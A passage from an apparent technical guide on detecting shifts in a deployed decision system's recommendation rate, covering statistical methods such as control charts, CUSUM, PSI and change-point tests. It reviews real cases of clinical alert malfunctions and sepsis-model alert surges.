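For the other baselines, the agency needs a way to distinguish a change in the system from a change in the applicants. Suppose it sorts applications into simple and complex ones, and the system refers 5% of the simple ones and 40% of the complex ones. When 80% of applications are simple, the overall referral rate is 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 40% = 12%. If the mix changes to 63% simple and 37% complex, the rate rises to about 18%, or 359 referrals a month, even though the system still refers each type at the same rate.

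Direct standardisation estimates what the current rate would be if the mix had stayed the same. The agency multiplies the current referral rate for each type by that type's share of applications in the baseline period, and adds up the results:

standardised rate = Σ (baseline share of type × current referral rate for type)

In this example, the standardised rate is still 12%, so the change in mix explains the whole increase. If the system had also started referring 10% of simple applications, the standardised rate would be 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 40% = 16%, and the agency would have reason to investigate. The agency still needs to report the unadjusted rate, because caseworkers have to deal with all 359 referrals.

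The method becomes unreliable when a type has few cases. If a type made up 5% of applications in the baseline period but only ten applications of that type arrive this month, one extra referral among them raises the standardised rate by half a percentage point. The agency can combine small types or use a longer period.

Adjustment can also hide a fault, especially if the system itself assigns the case type. Suppose the applicants have not changed, but after an update the system mislabels 340 simple applications a month as complex. It then refers 40% of them instead of 5%, which adds 119 referrals. The agency's figures depend on whose labels it uses:

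| In one month | Using the system's labels | Using caseworkers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple applications | 1,260, of which 63 referred (5%) | 1,600, of which 199 referred (12.4%) |
| Complex applications | 740, of which 296 referred (40%) | 400, of which 160 referred (40%) |
| Overall referral rate | 18% | 18% |
| Standardised rate | 12% | 18% |

This fault is obvious from the caseworkers' labels, but from the system's labels it looks exactly like the harmless change in mix. The agency should therefore take case types from a source the system cannot affect, such as answers on the application form, or have caseworkers label a random sample without seeing the system's labels.

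Even an independent label can be the wrong thing to adjust for. In Kelly and colleagues' archive, the system recalled a larger share of the women imaged on a newer machine. If a clinic replaced its old machines and then standardised its recall rate by machine type, the rise in recalls would largely disappear from its figures, even though more women were being called back. An operator should adjust for differences that change how many cases need attention, such as the complexity of an application, but not for differences that only change how the system responds.

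### When to reset the baseline

A fixed baseline eventually goes out of date. If the agency replaces its application form and the referral rate settles at 10%, a baseline of 12% will keep producing alarms about a change that everyone understands. It could also hide a new fault that pushes the rate back up to 12%.

NHS England and NHS Improvement recommend recalculating a baseline only if a change is statistically significant, has an identifiable cause, and has lasted for enough data points. They use dice rolls to illustrate the risk of recalculating too soon. After 15 ordinary rolls, they added 20 to each of the next 12 to imitate a lasting improvement. An analyst who recalculated the limits from the first four higher results would have flagged three later rolls as unusual, although the dice had not changed.

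The number of points needed is partly a matter of judgement. *Application of Statistical Process Control Charts Rules, An Art or Science?* (Bahuleyan, 2025) reports that the NHS guide team suggested at least eight after the process has settled, and ideally 15 to 20. The agency would have to wait eight months to reset its baseline with monthly figures, or about two with weekly figures, although each weekly figure would vary more by chance. In the meantime, it could rerun past applications through the new version to estimate a provisional rate.

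*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating baselines at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, as well as after model updates or large shifts in the data. If recalibrating means replacing the baseline with the latest figures, a regular schedule has the same weakness as a rolling average. In the earlier example of slow drift, each quarterly reset would add another 0.6 percentage points of drift to the baseline without flagging it. It would be safer to review the baseline every quarter and reset it only when someone can explain the change.

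Sometimes the system should change instead of the baseline. When Kelly and colleagues found their recall rates too high, they raised the cut-off rather than accept the new rates as normal. They aimed for a rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. One screening service then met this target, but the other remained more than five points above the human reader.

At the benefits agency, the data analyst can propose resetting the baseline, and the senior caseworker and IT lead can confirm what caused the change. A manager who is not judged on the system's results should approve the reset, because otherwise the people responsible for an alarm could silence it by moving the baseline. The provider can supply evidence but should not have a say in the decision. The agency should record the old and new values, the date, the reason and the name of the person who approved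 the reset.

A team that adopts a new baseline should keep calculating the difference from the old one, because the new baseline can hide a change. In a training scenario from the NHS guide, a hospital begins to send patients text reminders, and an analyst accidentally includes the new figures when recalculating the average number of missed appointments. The average falls from 20 to 18.9, and the chart no longer shows any improvement. When the analyst restores the original baseline, the improvement reappears.

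Several small baseline resets can also hide a large change. The agency might raise its expected referral rate from 12% to 13%, then to 14% and 15%, with a good reason each time. Only a comparison with the original 12% would show that the system now refers 60 more people a month than its documentation led the agency to expect.

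## Detecting a shift in the recommendation rate

The agency expects 240 referrals a month, but it will rarely get exactly that number. Suppose the system has a 12% chance of referring each application, independently of the others. The monthly rate then varies by chance, with a standard error of

SE = √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n) = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 2,000) ≈ 0.73 percentage points

where p₀ is the baseline rate and n is the number of applications. In about two months out of three, the rate would fall between 11.3% and 12.7%. The agency needs a way to tell this ordinary variation from a real change.

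### Control charts

A control chart plots each month's rate between two control limits, the values beyond which the agency treats a result as unlikely to be chance. The usual limits are three standard errors either side of the baseline:

p₀ ± 3 × SE = 12% ± 2.2 points, or 9.8% to 14.2%

The agency would therefore get an alarm in any month with 284 or more referrals, or with 196 or fewer. If the rate jumps to 18%, the month's 360 referrals are more than eight standard errors above the baseline, and the alarm goes off at once. A month at 14%, with 280 referrals, stays just inside the limit.

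If nothing changes, about one month in 370 falls outside the limits by chance. However, small shifts can go unnoticed for a long time. If the true rate rises to 14% and stays there, each month has about a 41% chance of triggering the alarm, so the agency would wait two or three months on average. If the true rate rises only to 13%, the chance is about 6% a month and the average wait is 17 months. By then the system would have made about 340 extra referrals.

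These limits also assume that the 12% is exact. If the provider measured it on only 2,000 cases, the baseline has its own standard error, and the agency should use a test that accounts for sampling error in both the baseline and current rates, such as the two-sample z test that Dolin and colleagues describe. The limits would then widen to about 8.9% and 15.1%.

### Adding up small departures

A control chart judges each month separately, so five months in a row at 13.5% count for no more than one. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces to a 1954 paper by Page, adds the departures together. The agency first expresses each month's rate pₜ as a number of standard errors from the baseline, and then updates a running total:

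zₜ = (pₜ − p₀) / SE

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The alarm goes off when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is subtracted every month so that ordinary variation does not build up, and the total never drops below zero. A second total uses −zₜ in place of zₜ to detect falls. The statistics package SigmaXL defaults to k = 0.5 and h = 5.

At a steady 14%, z is 2.75, so the total grows by about 2.25 a month and triggers the alarm in the third month, when it reaches 6.76. At a steady 13%, the alarm goes off in the sixth month, compared with an average of 17 months for the control chart. The agency gets this faster detection without more false alarms. With these settings, a stable process produces one about every 465 months.

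The allowance determines which shifts the chart finds fastest. Bourazas (2026) explains in the university slides *Statistical Process Control* that the best value is half the shift one wants to detect. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard error, which is a rise to 12.7% for the agency. If the agency only cared about rises to 14% or more, it could use an allowance of about 1.4 and lower the limit.

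A higher limit h causes fewer false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of auditing methods for clinical risk models, tried several limits on 48 simulated runs with an artificial shift. Raising the limit from four to eight standard deviations cut the number of runs with a false alarm from 11 to 3. The chart detected the shift in 38 runs, down from 41, and the median delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods.

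CUSUM's main weakness is that it also adds up errors in the baseline. Suppose the system's true rate at the agency has always been 12.7%, one standard error above the documented 12%. The total then grows by about 0.5 a month and passes 5 in the 11th month, although the rate has not changed. This error would not trigger an alarm on a control chart for years. Before acting on a slow CUSUM alarm, the agency should check whether the true rate was ever 12%.

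An alternative is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives recent months more weight:

Eₜ = λ × pₜ + (1 − λ) × Eₜ₋₁

With λ = 0.2, the average starts at 12%, and each month's new average is a fifth of that month's rate plus four-fifths of the previous average. Averaging removes much of the chance variation, so the long-run control limits narrow to 12% ± 0.73 points. Dolin and colleagues recommend EWMA for gradual changes and CUSUM for small, persistent ones, but in practice the two perform similarly. If the referral rate rises by 0.2 points a month with no chance variation, EWMA gives an alarm in the seventh month, CUSUM in the eighth and the control chart in the 11th.

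CUSUM can also update after every case instead of every month. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, did this for two commercial products that read chest X-rays. For each type of finding, they used baseline cases to estimate the chance that the product would report it, given the patient's age and sex. They then kept one running total of the evidence that the odds of a positive output had doubled, and another of the evidence that the odds had halved. The method uses the products' outputs and doesn't require the correct answers.

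Let π be the documented chance that the agency's system refers a given applicant. To look for a doubling of the odds of referral, the agency adds ln(2 / (1 + π)) to the total for each application the system refers and subtracts ln(1 + π) for each one it does not. The total again never drops below zero.

| Applicant | Documented chance of referral | If referred | If not referred |
|---|---|---|---|
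| Self-employed | 30% | +0.43 | −0.26 |
| Other | 10% | +0.60 | −0.10 |

The chart gives less weight to a referral of a self-employed applicant because such referrals are more expected. This weighting adjusts for case mix with each new case.

No simple formula gives the alarm limit when the expected chance varies from case to case. Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 stable sequences for each type of finding and chose the limit that about 5% of them would cross. They ran many charts at once without correcting for multiple testing, so some of the alarms may have been due to chance.

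### The population stability index

Banks mostly use a different measure, the population stability index (PSI), to check whether current borrowers still resemble the ones used to build a credit-scoring model. It compares the share of cases in each category now, pᵢ, with the baseline share, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean that the model needs rebuilding. For the agency's two outputs, a rise in referrals from 12% to 18% gives

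(0.18 − 0.12) × ln(0.18 / 0.12) + (0.82 − 0.88) × ln(0.82 / 0.88) = 0.024 + 0.004 ≈ 0.03

The PSI is far below 0.1, even though the system is referring 50% more people. The referral rate would have to double to about 24% for the PSI to reach 0.1, and rise to about 32% for the PSI to exceed 0.25.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and cut-offs of the population stability index to a 1994 credit-scoring text by Lewis. Lewis gave the cut-offs in an example and did not tie them to a sample size or a particular amount of change. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use the cut-offs without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

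The cut-offs are unnecessary because, if nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories. With two categories, chance alone produces a value above 9 about 0.27% of the time, the same false-alarm rate as the control chart. The agency's rise to 18% gives a value of 57. The matching PSI cut-off is 9 / 2,000 = 0.0045, less than a twentieth of the customary 0.1.

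In small samples, by contrast, the customary cut-offs raise false alarms. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases in ten equal categories, with no change in the population, and the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of them. With 500 cases and a moderate shift, it almost never did, which is to be expected because the true value of the index in that simulation was 0.1. The second result still confirms that the same cut-off means different things at different sample sizes.

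Potgieter and colleagues propose replacing the PSI with a chi-square measure, Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ. With only two outputs, n times this measure equals z², so it adds no information to the control chart. Their more useful idea is to test whether the change exceeds a tolerable amount, rather than whether there has been any change. However, their recommended tolerance is a multiple of the standard error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With their usual multiple of 0.7, the agency would tolerate a shift of 0.5 points, but an agency with 100 times as many applications would tolerate only 0.05. It seems better to base the tolerance on how many extra referrals the caseworkers can handle.

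### Comparing the whole range of scores

The PSI is more useful when applied to the risk scores, which contain information that the referral rate leaves out. Suppose the agency divides its scores into five bands, with the cut-off for referral at 70:

| Score | Baseline | Scores rise generally | Scores bunch below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | 50% | 40% | 38% |
| 40–59 | 26% | 25% | 26% |
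| 60–69 | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| 70–84 | 8% | 11% | 8% |
| 85–100 | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| Referral rate | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| PSI on all five bands | – | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| PSI on the two outputs | – | 0.03 | 0 |

When scores bunch below the cut-off, a control chart of the referral rate shows no change, even though 240 more applications a month now score between 60 and 69. A small further rise in their scores could double the number of referrals, and the PSI on the score bands gives a warning before this happens. When scores rise generally, the PSI is 0.07, and an agency following the customary PSI thresholds would do nothing about 120 extra referrals. Chance alone would rarely push the five-band PSI above 0.01, so the agency should investigate in both cases.

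An average score can also hide offsetting changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) recommends checking the detailed data as well as the groups the model uses, because the detailed data may shift first.

*Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* also compares whole distributions, on the grounds that the correct answers in breast screening arrive too late for control charts. This is a good argument against charting accuracy, but not against charting the recall rate, which is available the same day.

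The choice of bands affects the PSI. Merging bands can lower the PSI but never raise it, as the two-output figures in the table show. Very small bands can become empty, which makes the logarithm in the formula undefined and the PSI infinite. Potgieter and colleagues leave empty bands out of the formula, but then a band that disappears altogether adds nothing to the index. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) discusses a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. It remains stable when a band empties but is less sensitive to real shifts.

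The chi-square approximation also becomes unreliable with small bands. The agency can instead find a cut-off by simulation. It would draw 2,000 applications at random from the baseline distribution, calculate the PSI and repeat this thousands of times. The cut-off is the value that only 0.27% of the simulated months exceed.

### Finding out when the change began

The date of an alarm is not the date of the change, and Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, criticises existing methods for confusing the two. An agency that looks for a cause in the wrong month may wrongly attribute the change to a software update. Change-point methods estimate the date of the change by comparing every possible starting month.

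One of these is the generalised likelihood ratio test. For each possible starting month, the agency asks how much better a new rate fits the data since then than the baseline of 12% does. With a normal approximation, the improvement in fit is

G = (sum of the z values since the starting month)² / number of months since then

where the count includes the starting month. Suppose the agency has these figures at the end of July:

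| Month | Referrals | CUSUM total | G if the change began this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 236 | 0 | 6.0 |
| February | 247 | 0 | 7.6 |
| March | 231 | 0 | 7.8 |
| April | 244 | 0 | 11.8 |
| May | 271 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| June | 266 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| July | 279 | 5.1 | 7.2 |

No month reached 284 referrals, so the control chart gave no alarm. The CUSUM chart gave one in July. G is highest for May, so the agency should first look for something that happened in May. April is less likely but still possible.

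The highest G also tests for a shift, although choosing the highest from seven starting months makes a high value more likely by chance. Even allowing for this, a G as high as 14.5 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 such periods.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, note that CUSUM and EWMA assume a known mean and variance before the change, while likelihood ratio and other change-point methods can work without them. An agency that distrusts the documented 12% rate could therefore use one of these other methods to estimate both the old rate and the new one from its data. It would need more data to do so, because the old rate would no longer be taken as known.

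In *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, Röchner and Rothlauf (2023) describe a comparison of six statistical methods on four clinical decision-support systems. Every method found the known malfunctions, so the choice of method may matter less for large faults than for small ones that nobody has noticed yet.

### Seasons and other extra variation

The January rise to 15% from seasonal workers would set off a chart centred on 12% every year. Feng and colleagues suggest calculating the expected value from the known sources of variation and charting the difference. For the agency, the January figures would be

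z = (January rate − 15%) / √(0.15 × 0.85 / 2,000), with limits of 12.6% and 17.4%

The January alarm then disappears. A January rate of 12% now falls below the lower limit, which it would not do on the ordinary chart. A rate that low may mean that the seasonal workers did not apply this year, or that the system stopped referring them. The same adjusted z values can go into a CUSUM chart, where an unadjusted January would add 3.6 to the total and leave it close to the limit for months.

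Even after this adjustment, the rate may vary more than the standard error predicts. The formula assumes that the system refers each application independently and with the same underlying chance every month. These assumptions may not hold if, for example, an employer lays off 100 people in one week, or an advice charity helps dozens of applicants fill in the form in the same way. Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion.

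The agency can check the standard-error formula by calculating the standard deviation of z over a stable baseline period. If the formula is right, the result should be close to 1. If it is 1.5, limits set at three standard errors are really at two, and false alarms occur about every 22 months instead of every 370. Multiplying the width of the limits by 1.5 corrects this and moves them to 8.7% and 15.3%. This is a simple form of Laney's p′ chart, which is used in quality control.

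Overdispersion matters most for systems that handle many cases. Suppose the underlying rate varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. For the agency, this adds only about a fifth to the ordinary variation. But a national system with 200,000 applications a month has a standard error of 0.07 points, so its true variation would be about seven times the standard error. An uncorrected chart would give alarms in most months.

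Another way to allow for extra variation is to base the limits on the differences between consecutive months. An individuals chart sets them at the mean ± 2.66 times the average month-to-month difference. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* uses this type of chart for monthly results from a blood-culture prediction model. If the agency's rate changes by an average of 1.23 points from one month to the next, the limits are again 8.7% and 15.3%. The method needs no assumption about where the variation comes from, but if the system was already faulty and erratic during the baseline period, the limits will be too wide.

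Wider limits do not correct for dependence between successive results. If high months tend to follow high months, a CUSUM chart counts what is really the same event several times. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) finds this weakness in monitors for forecasting models that update themselves, where dependence between forecast errors can carry over into the scores. The agency should check whether consecutive z values in its baseline period are correlated, and if they are, chart the part of each month's rate that the previous month does not predict.

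### Small numbers of cases

Suppose a small office handles 50 applications a month, of which the system should refer six. The standard error is 4.6 points, so the usual limits are −1.8% and 25.8%. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart could never signal a fall, even if the system stopped referring anyone.

The upper limit is also less reliable than it looks, because small counts do not follow the normal distribution. It corresponds to 13 referrals, which have a 0.5% chance in any month under the binomial distribution, nearly four times the intended 0.135%. The software manual *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* therefore lets the user specify limits as probabilities. With exact binomial probabilities, the office would set its upper limit at 15 referrals.

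This prevents the extra false alarms but makes the chart even less sensitive. The office could combine several months, but it would then have to wait for the end of each period. The case-by-case CUSUM that Luis and colleagues used is a better choice because it updates with every application and can detect a fall as well as a rise. However, with 50 applications a month, a rise from 12% to 14% means only one extra referral a month, and any method would need years to distinguish this from chance.

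### Tests that remain valid however often the agency looks

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If the agency tests each month separately at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. Farran notes that any such test will eventually give a false alarm if repeated long enough. Three-standard-error limits only delay this, and the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is still about 28%.

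Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem by simulating a stable process 1,000 times and applying an ordinary confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. The bound failed at that rate when they checked it once, but when they checked it repeatedly as data came in, the share of simulated runs with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

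One correction divides the permitted error among the checks, giving each later check a smaller share. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this too and found that it made the test much weaker. Under one of their schemes, an agency that permitted a total error of 5% would have only 0.02% for its 12th monthly check.

Their own method uses bounds that hold at every moment simultaneously. Let L be a lower bound on the model's error rate since deployment, U an upper bound on its error rate at validation, and ε the increase that the operator will tolerate. The alarm goes off when

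L > U + ε

The operator can choose the bounds so that the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most, for example, 5%, however often anyone checks. The tolerance ε also lets the method ignore harmless changes. The method requires correct answers for at least some cases, but the same kind of bound works for any quantity between 0 and 1, so the agency could apply it to the referral rate, which can be measured without correct answers.

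In a simple version, the agency starts with an evidence score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.14 / 0.12 for each application the system refers and by 0.86 / 0.88 for each one it does not. Each ratio is the probability of that output at a 14% referral rate divided by its probability at a 12% rate. If the true rate is 12% or less, the chance that the score ever reaches 20, which sets off the alarm, is at most 1 in 20. If the rate is 14% from the start, a first month with 280 referrals raises the score to about 37, so the alarm goes off that month.

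The score takes longer to detect a change that comes later. A month with 240 referrals divides the score by about 32. After a year of stable months, the score would take 13 months at a rate of 14% to reach 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas's average error since deployment has a similar problem, because a long period of low error dilutes a recent period of high error.

One remedy is to start a new test every month and give an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. The agency then gets an average of at least 20 months between false alarms, instead of a 5% chance of ever giving one. To get an average of at least 370 months, it would raise the threshold from 20 to 370, and a steady rate of 14% would still trigger the alarm in the second month. The CUSUM chart took three months, mainly because its allowance was set for a smaller shift.

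*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) extends the idea of repeated restarts and shows that the expected delay shortens as the harm from the change increases.

### Sequential tests without correct answers

These tests show only that the referral rate has changed. Researchers have recently tried to detect whether the system is making more errors, using few or no known correct answers. Amoukou and colleagues, for example, train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states that the guarantees of methods like this depend on assumptions about the deployed model that are difficult to check, and usually require many cases.

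*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that uses disagreement between models as a sign of trouble, which helps it ignore changes in the data that do not make the deployed model worse. The method's guarantee holds only under certain assumptions about how the data change.

No purely label-free method can detect concept drift that changes neither the applications nor the system's outputs, as with the new savings law.

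Zhang and colleagues avoid these assumptions by using a small number of correct answers. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = estimated error on the unlabelled cases + (true error − estimated error) on the labelled cases

Suppose the agency has caseworkers judge 100 random applications, and a second model estimates the system's errors on all 2,000. The second model estimates an error rate of 6% for the 1,900 applications nobody judged and 5% for the other 100. The caseworkers find the system was wrong on 8% of the 100. The second model therefore underestimated the error rate on those 100 by 3 points, and the corrected estimate is 6% + 3% = 9%, compared with 7% at validation.

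The guarantee on false alarms holds even if the second model is inaccurate, though the estimate becomes less precise. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which included language models, the method detected harmful changes sooner than methods that used only labelled or only unlabelled cases. However, the 100 applications have to be a random sample, and the agency's ordinary checks are not.

### Choosing a method

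The agency can run a control chart and a CUSUM chart on the same monthly figures with almost no extra work, and add other methods where its data require them.

| Situation | Suitable method | At the benefits agency | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Control chart | 18% gives an alarm in the first month | Misses small shifts |
| Small shift that lasts | CUSUM | 14% gives an alarm in the third month, 13% in the sixth | An inaccurate baseline causes false alarms |
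| Slow slide | EWMA or CUSUM with a fixed baseline | A rise of 0.2 points a month gives an alarm in the seventh or eighth month | A moving baseline would hide the slide |
| Low volume | Case-by-case CUSUM, or a control chart with exact binomial limits | An office with 50 applications a month sets its upper limit at 15 referrals | Small shifts take years to detect |
| Seasonal series | Control chart or CUSUM on the difference from the expected seasonal rate | January limits of 12.6% and 17.4% | One unusual year distorts the expected rate |
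| More variation than the formula predicts | Control chart with wider limits, or an individuals chart | Limits of 8.7% and 15.3% | An erratic baseline period makes the limits too wide |
| Unknown starting date | Change-point method | A July alarm points back to May | Neighbouring months may fit almost as well |
| Scores move but the rate does not | PSI on score bands, with a cut-off based on sample size | Bunching below the cut-off gives a PSI of 0.12 | The customary cut-offs ignore sample size |
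| Checks at any time | Always-valid test, restarted regularly | 14% gives an alarm in the second month | Without restarts, a long stable period delays the alarm |

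## What rate monitoring has caught and missed

Some of the most detailed field evidence on output rates comes from hospitals and is about ten years old. It concerns alerts that follow fixed rules, such as one that suggests a thyroid test for anyone who has taken a certain drug for a year without being tested. These alerts have no training data to go out of date, but like machine-learned models, they depend on codes, data feeds and software updates, and most of the faults arose in these.

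### Four faults at one hospital

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used a record system it had built itself, with alerts that reminded doctors about tests and treatments. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four faults in these alerts. They estimated how many alerts the system should have produced during each fault by fitting a trend to the alert's daily counts before and after it, allowing for quiet weekends.

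| Alert | Cause of the fault | Difference from the expected count | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's code changed, but the rule did not | 9,774 too few (29%) | Over three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions and left them blank | 176,708 too few | 850 days | Researchers saw the gap on a graph |
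| All alerts | A software upgrade | 859,182 too many (3.3 times the expected count) | A few days | Users complained at once |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients | An outside drug database failed after a restart | 69,592 too many (3.8 times the expected count) | 19 days | Users complained almost at once |

The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so these faults affected far fewer patients than the counts suggest.

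The amiodarone fault was the hardest to see. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still checked for 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, and the alert applied only after a year of treatment, so the fault had no effect on the counts for the first year. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as some existing patients stopped taking the drug and new patients started under the new code. In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the system when the alert failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

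Wright and colleagues could estimate the shortfall because they knew when the fault began and left the affected period out of the trend. An operator watching the counts in real time would not have known when it began, and a moving baseline would have fallen along with the counts, hiding much of the decline.

The lead-test fault, by contrast, was obvious without statistical tests once the researchers plotted all 201 active alerts. An alert that should have appeared about 200 times a day had stopped, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four continued as usual. By the time the researchers saw this, someone had already removed the blank conditions without recording it. The hospital's manual change log had no entry for this rule since 2006, and a bug had spoiled the automatic log, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

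The two faults that produced too many alerts were obvious to users. After the software upgrade, the system suggested a mammogram and a cervical smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. Even so, the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of the faults users had noticed. Users reported the drug-database fault almost immediately, but it still took several weeks to trace and fix.

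Wright and colleagues then surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had experienced at least one such malfunction, and 19 experienced them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only six had found any by reviewing reports on the system's performance. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, and people who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more likely to reply. On the other hand, users rarely report an alert that fails to appear, so the respondents may have had faults they never heard about.

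### Checking every alert

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for similar faults at Oregon Health & Science University, which uses Epic's commercial record system. One of the researchers inspected graphs of 226 rule-based alerts over five years, a total of 8,300 alert-months (one alert active for one month), and picked out 21 that looked abnormal. Four were real faults, eight were expected changes, and the team could not classify the other nine.

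Neither users nor the hospital's own analysts had noticed any of the four faults:

- An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin fell from at least 60 a month to fewer than ten, after routine maintenance changed which entry doctors found when they searched for the drug.
- A flu vaccination alert stayed off for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave.
- An alert about missing height measurements in a cancer clinic stopped when the clinic's department code went out of use.
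- An edit to a heart disease alert should have reduced the number of alerts, but the number at least doubled. The researchers never found out why.

Between 19% and 62% of the 21 candidates were real faults, depending on how many of the nine unclassified cases were faults. The researchers had trouble classifying those nine because some of the changes were years old and the software had overwritten earlier versions of the rules. They expected anomalies to be much easier to explain when found early.

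The team also tested control charts on the 154 alerts whose history was stable enough. Of these, 19 had looked abnormal to the researcher, and the charts flagged 18 of them. The charts also flagged 44 alerts that had looked normal. The paper therefore reports a sensitivity of 95% and a precision of 29%. Both figures measure agreement with one researcher's visual judgment, since the team did not investigate the 44 alerts. Many of these were probably false alarms, because limits of three standard errors alone would flag about 15% of perfectly stable alerts at least once in five years of monthly data, and the team also applied three other alarm rules.

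Control charts flagged three of the four confirmed faults, but the paper reports that the fourth, in the flu alert, was found only by visual inspection. An alert that normally doesn't fire for half the year has no steady rate to chart, so its failure to fire in winter is visible only against a seasonal baseline.

These problems occur at more than two hospitals. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* analyses 68 cases from 14 US sites with various record systems. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) adds that the same patterns of malfunction tend to recur across healthcare organisations because of shared causes such as software releases and changes in clinical advice.

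The choice of method matters most for slow faults. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six methods on four alerts with known faults. Five of the methods found the faults in the lead alert and in a pneumococcal vaccination alert. The sixth, a change-point method based on medians, found the fault in the amiodarone alert. The abstract reports no detection for the fourth alert, which recommends aspirin to heart patients. Röchner and Rothlauf appear to be summarising this comparison when they write that every method found the known malfunctions, which overstates the original results. An operator who ran only one of the six methods could have missed at least one known fault.

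### Machine-learned systems

Evidence on learned models is more limited. Onieva, Louis and colleagues (2022) followed a breast screening product at 66 US clinical settings for a year, and reported the results in *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use*, a conference abstract from the product's own vendor. The software labelled 303,222 examinations as suspicious or not, at three cut-offs. At each cut-off, the share labelled suspicious never differed by more than 1.5 percentage points between any two months, and the researchers concluded that no significant drift had occurred.

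The abstract does not give the rates, and a difference of 1.5 points would matter much more at a rate of 3% than at 40%. With about 25,000 examinations a month, the standard error is at most 0.31 points, but at one cut-off the monthly rates had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. This suggests slightly more variation than chance would produce, provided the months were of similar size.

Pooling the sites could also have hidden a local fault. If one of 66 equally busy sites began labelling 20% of its examinations suspicious instead of 10%, the overall rate would rise by only about 0.15 percentage points. The series has no data from before launch, so it could not have shown a jump at launch like the one Kelly and colleagues found in London. The study also did not measure accuracy.

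A much larger change occurred early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Epic Sepsis Model, used in many US hospitals, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 (43%), although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

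Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to cancelled operations and sicker remaining patients. The cancellations cannot explain the whole rise, because even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the 6,634 remaining patients would have been a rate of only 14%. The rest came from additional alerts, and the researchers did not assess how many of these were correct.

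The University of Michigan switched the alerts off three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had complained about the number of alerts. A control chart could have given an earlier warning. The weekly figures for all 24 hospitals include eight weeks before the first case, from which one can calculate limits for an individuals chart:

| Week, counted from the first case | Patients | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
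|---|---|---|---|
| Upper control limit | – | 1,009 | 9.9% |
| Days 0–6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| Days 7–13 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Days 14–20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Days 21–27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |

A chart of the share would have raised an alarm after the second week, one to two weeks before Michigan acted. A chart of the alert count would have taken a week longer, because the fall in patients at first hid the rise in alerts per patient. This calculation has the benefit of hindsight and uses only eight baseline weeks. A single hospital's figures would also have been noisier, and the change in the alert rate varied more among smaller hospitals.

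### A recommendation that disappeared

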